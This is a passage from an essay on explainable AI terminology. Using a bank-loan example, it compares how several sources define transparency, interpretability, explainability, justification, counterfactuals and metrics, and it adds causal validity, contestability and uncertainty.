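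Researchers also blur the distinction between justifying an output and faithfully explaining it. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) defines explainability as the ability to give a "reason or justification" for an output after the fact. The paper presents a system whose modules write justifications for their classifications, but it does not evaluate their quality. A reader who takes "explainability" to imply faithfulness would assume, without evidence from the paper, that these justifications reflect how the system reached its classifications.

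The ISO/IEC draft is more helpful on black boxes because it names the secret kind and the complex kind separately. It calls a model a *closed box* if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an *opaque box* if the model is not intelligible in itself.

The table below applies these definitions to two things the bank might offer.

| Source | Being able to follow the loan formula | A list of attributions in A's letter |
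|---|---|---|
| Working definitions given earlier | Interpretability | Explainability |
| Miller | Interpretability or explainability | An explanation |
| Arrieta and colleagues | Interpretability or transparency | Explainability |
| NIST | Explainability | Interpretability, if the list conveys why the bank refused |
| ISO/IEC (draft) | Intrinsic interpretability | A post-hoc explanation, which serves explainability |
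| Saeed and Omlin | No separate term | Explainability, plus interpretability if the list makes sense to A |
| Zhong | Interpretability of the model | Explainability of the result, plus interpretability of the explanation if A understands it |

### Six terms of different kinds

Even if everyone agreed on definitions, the six terms would still refer to different kinds of things. Transparency, interpretability and explainability are properties, but each depends on a person as well as a system. An analyst may be able to see a formula that is hidden from A, and an accountant may easily understand a formula that baffles somebody who has never seen a negative number used as a weight.

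A counterfactual is one form that an explanation can take, alongside attributions, rules and similar past cases. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) treats it this way. The paper defines seven terms for AI systems that analyse images of tissue, but it leaves counterfactuals out of that list and introduces them later as one method of explaining by example.

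Justification is a normative demand, whereas the other terms concern what a system does and what people know about it. Metrics are used to test the rest, so a bank cannot give a customer a faithfulness score in place of an explanation, because there must be an explanation to score.

The list is therefore an untidy classification. If the bank sends A a counterfactual, it could claim to have provided both explainability and a counterfactual explanation with one sentence. An auditor who reported that a system met four of the six would be counting things that should not be added together.

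Listing the six terms together still makes sense, because people ask for each of them separately and an answer to one request may not answer the others. A loan applicant could have faithful attributions and still not know whether a raise would help. Counterfactuals belong on the list partly because they can answer that question without explaining how the model works. Metrics belong there because the other five are easy to claim but hard to verify. The six work well as a checklist of questions to ask the bank, as long as nobody treats them as equal parts of one quality.

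### Cases in which the terms come apart

The loan model and a few variants show that the bank can provide one of the six without another.

| Case | What the bank does | What is present | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published but not followable | Releases every parameter of a billion-parameter network | Transparency | Interpretability |
| Followable but secret | Shows the loan formula only to its own analysts | Interpretability for the analysts | Transparency towards A |
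| Explained but unfaithfully | Tells A that it refuses people only because they earn under 45,000 | An explanation that A can understand | Faithfulness: A would still score −0.75 at that income |
| Explained but without a remedy | Tells A that low income and a missed payment counted most against the application | A faithful explanation | A counterfactual |
| Changeable but unjustified | Deducts 0.6 for living in a certain district, and tells an applicant that moving would reverse the refusal | A valid counterfactual | Justification |
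| Justified but unexplained | Uses a network that independent reviewers found accurate and fair, and sends A a bare refusal | A justification for using the network | An explanation |
| Measured but uninformative | Sends everyone it refuses the words "your income" | A perfect score for stability | A faithful explanation |

Innani and colleagues describe a similar separation in medicine. A company may sell software that highlights suspicious areas of a tissue slide but withhold the model's design and the make-up of the patient group it was trained on. The software comes with explanations, but a hospital cannot tell whether its patients resemble those in the training data.

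Some of these terms are less separate than they look. A can't understand a model "from the model itself" without access to it, so a model's interpretability for a given person depends on its transparency towards that person. The secret formula is interpretable but not transparent only because the analysts can see it and A can't.

A readable model also needs explaining. Zhong points out that seeing the whole structure of a linear formula or rule list may not answer a question about an alternative. If A asks why a neighbour got a loan, someone has to get the neighbour's figures, work out both scores and say which differences mattered. The formula makes this easy, but A may not know how to do it.

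A counterfactual can help to expose an unjustified rule. In the district example, suppose the applicant has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 25 and no missed payments. The original formula gives a score of 0.5, and the deduction lowers it to −0.1. The bank's advice to move is accurate and changes only one input. It is also useful to anyone who wants to object, because it reveals that the bank penalises people for where they live.

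The case of a justified but unexplained refusal invites the most disagreement. On Loi and colleagues' view, the network's merits could be enough to justify refusing A. But if people are owed reasons for decisions that seriously affect them, the bank wrongs A by not giving any, however good its network is. The decision may then be justified even though the bank's treatment of A is not. The case therefore cleanly separates justification from explanation only if treating people properly doesn't include giving them reasons.

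### What the six leave out

Justification is the only one of the six that requires a model to work well. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European cancer society ESMO, that considered how to judge AI tests for cancer. The panel classed good performance, reliable reference data and the ability to work on new patients as essential, but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues say explainability is not always necessary but contributes strongly to trust, especially when a tool is new or the stakes are high.

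Their seven terms include interpretability, explainability, transparency and justifiability, all fairly close to terms in the list of six. The other three are additions.

| Term | Question | Possible test in A's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal validity | Does the feature that an explanation points to really influence the output? | Remove the missed payment and see whether the score rises |
| Causability | Does the explanation help an expert form a useful causal understanding? | Ask loan officers whether the stated reason fits what they know about default |
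| Contestability | Can people inspect, challenge, override or appeal the output? | See whether A can get a wrong record corrected and the application reassessed |

Causal validity overlaps heavily with faithfulness, and deletion tests already measure it. The separate name is a reminder that a highlighted feature may only accompany the one the model uses. A heatmap might highlight a tumour when the network is responding to a pen mark beside it. Covering the tumour would then leave the output unchanged. The term concerns causes inside the model. For example, removing A's missed payment raises the score by 0.8 whether or not missed payments make people more likely to default.

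Causability, a term that Innani and colleagues take from Holzinger and others, depends on expert knowledge. Suppose a model predicts how long patients with a brain tumour will survive. If it relies on a pattern of dead tissue that pathologists already recognise as a bad sign, a faithful explanation will also be meaningful to them. If it relies on the edge of the slide, a faithful explanation will have no medical meaning. Low causability can therefore reveal a serious fault in the model. It could also accompany a real discovery, since a pattern that experts have not yet recognised would make little sense to them.

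Contestability is the most substantial addition because it is part of the procedure around the model. Innani and colleagues want pathologists to be able to override a result without extra trouble, and they want the disagreement recorded and used to monitor the system. The bank could provide all six items on the list without giving A anyone to complain to.

#### Uncertainty

The loan model estimates a 0.27 probability that A will repay, but this figure doesn't show how sure the bank can be of the estimate. Suppose the bank retrains the model on several random samples of its past loans, and A's estimates range from 0.20 to 0.35. All of these estimates would lead to a refusal. For another applicant, with an estimate of 0.45, the range might be 0.37 to 0.54, and some of those estimates would lead to approval. The bank could send both applicants the same kind of refusal letter, although the second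 refusal depended partly on which past loans were in the sample.

Innani and colleagues leave formal estimates of uncertainty to a separate field. This is a little awkward, since they also list a calibrated probability among the things that can make an output explainable. They do distinguish three kinds of doubtful case, each with its own method:

- An *unstable* case is close to the point where the decision changes, as with a score of −0.01. A counterfactual will reveal this because the necessary change is tiny.
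- An *ambiguous* case resembles past cases with conflicting outcomes. The bank could find it by looking up the most similar borrowers and discovering that half of them defaulted.
- An *out-of-distribution* case resembles nothing in the training data. If an applicant's debt ratio is 400, that input alone takes 16 points off the score, even if no past borrower's ratio was above 90. A measure of distance from past cases would give a warning that the score itself does not.

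#### The data and the people

Most of the six terms start from the finished model. The bank might have bought a third of its training records from a lender that counted a payment as missed after one day, while the bank waits 30 days. The weight of −0.8 would then reflect both forgetfulness and serious financial trouble. A could follow the formula perfectly, receive faithful attributions and test every counterfactual without discovering the difference in the records.

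Disclosure can reveal the problem if the bank knows to include it. NIST recommends tracking where training data came from and making decisions traceable to parts of that data. Zhong's "interpretability of data" also covers what each input means and how it was measured, which may matter more for A than the arithmetic.

The bank's staff also make decisions that people can't discover by studying the model. Somebody set the cut-off, decided when loan officers may overrule it, and chose who handles complaints. NIST includes such decisions within transparency and says that accountability presupposes transparency. But transparency alone isn't enough for accountability. A might learn who was on the committee that set the cut-off and still have no way to hold them responsible for it.

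### Standard definitions or stated questions

Most of the specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted common definitions. One from industry argued that a definition helps developers build tools properly when those tools can affect people's lives. Saeed and Omlin reviewed 58 papers and found that the lack of formal definitions and measures was among the most frequently raised problems. Researchers give the same idea different names and use one name for different ideas, which makes results hard to share. Without a satisfactory definition of interpretability, it is also hard to tell whether a new method has improved it.

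Afroogh and colleagues add that loose terms let some defenders of explainable AI stay "strategically flexible" when critics press them. For example, a bank might advertise explainable decisions and then, when someone shows that its letters misdescribe the model, reply that it only meant to offer justifications. Still, Afroogh and colleagues offer only provisional definitions for their own paper, not universal ones.

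Official definitions conflict. A supplier that promised the bank an "interpretable" system in NIST's sense would have to explain what the system's outputs mean. Under the ISO/IEC draft, an "intrinsically interpretable" model would have to hold its criteria in an intelligible form. A neural network with good documentation might meet the first requirement but not the second. NIST could remove this conflict in its revision, but a shared definition would still leave many questions open. ISO/IEC's definition of explainability, for instance, refers to "a given human audience", so someone has to specify the audience.

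The alternative is to state the question that each explanation answers. Zhong's framework requires a question, an audience and a context for every explanation. It also records the source, method, assumptions and limits of each claim. If nobody can trace where a claim came from, as with a reason that a language model writes out, the framework marks it as unresolved. Innani and colleagues similarly choose methods by asking where the model focused, how much each feature contributed, whether a region actually influences the output, what clinical reasons explain the decision, and what would change the prediction. Neither approach has had much testing. Zhong applied the framework to three outside examples without a second person to check the coding, and did not study users.

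Short questions can be as ambiguous as the terms they replace. A loan applicant might ask, "Would I have got the loan with an income of 60,000?" Miller counts "what if" questions like this as "how" questions. Čyras and colleagues group them with "why not" questions and reserve "how" for questions about modifying a system to get a better outcome. The applicant's question doesn't clearly fit any of NIST's three questions.

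The word "why" is even more ambiguous. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who separates "how come?" from "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. If A asks why a missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 points, the bank could give part of an explanation, that this weight fitted the past loans best, or the beginning of a justification, that it wants to avoid lending to people who will default.

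Standard definitions would help researchers find and compare each other's work, but a contract or regulation is safer with a full statement of the task. A requirement that "the credit model must be explainable" leaves the supplier free to choose almost any meaning in the table above. The bank could instead require the supplier to name, for each refused applicant, the two inputs that lowered the applicant's score the most compared with people who narrowly qualified. The supplier would have to use words that most applicants understood in a trial, and show that resetting those inputs raises the score. The two sides could check whether the system met these requirements without agreeing on what "explainable" means.
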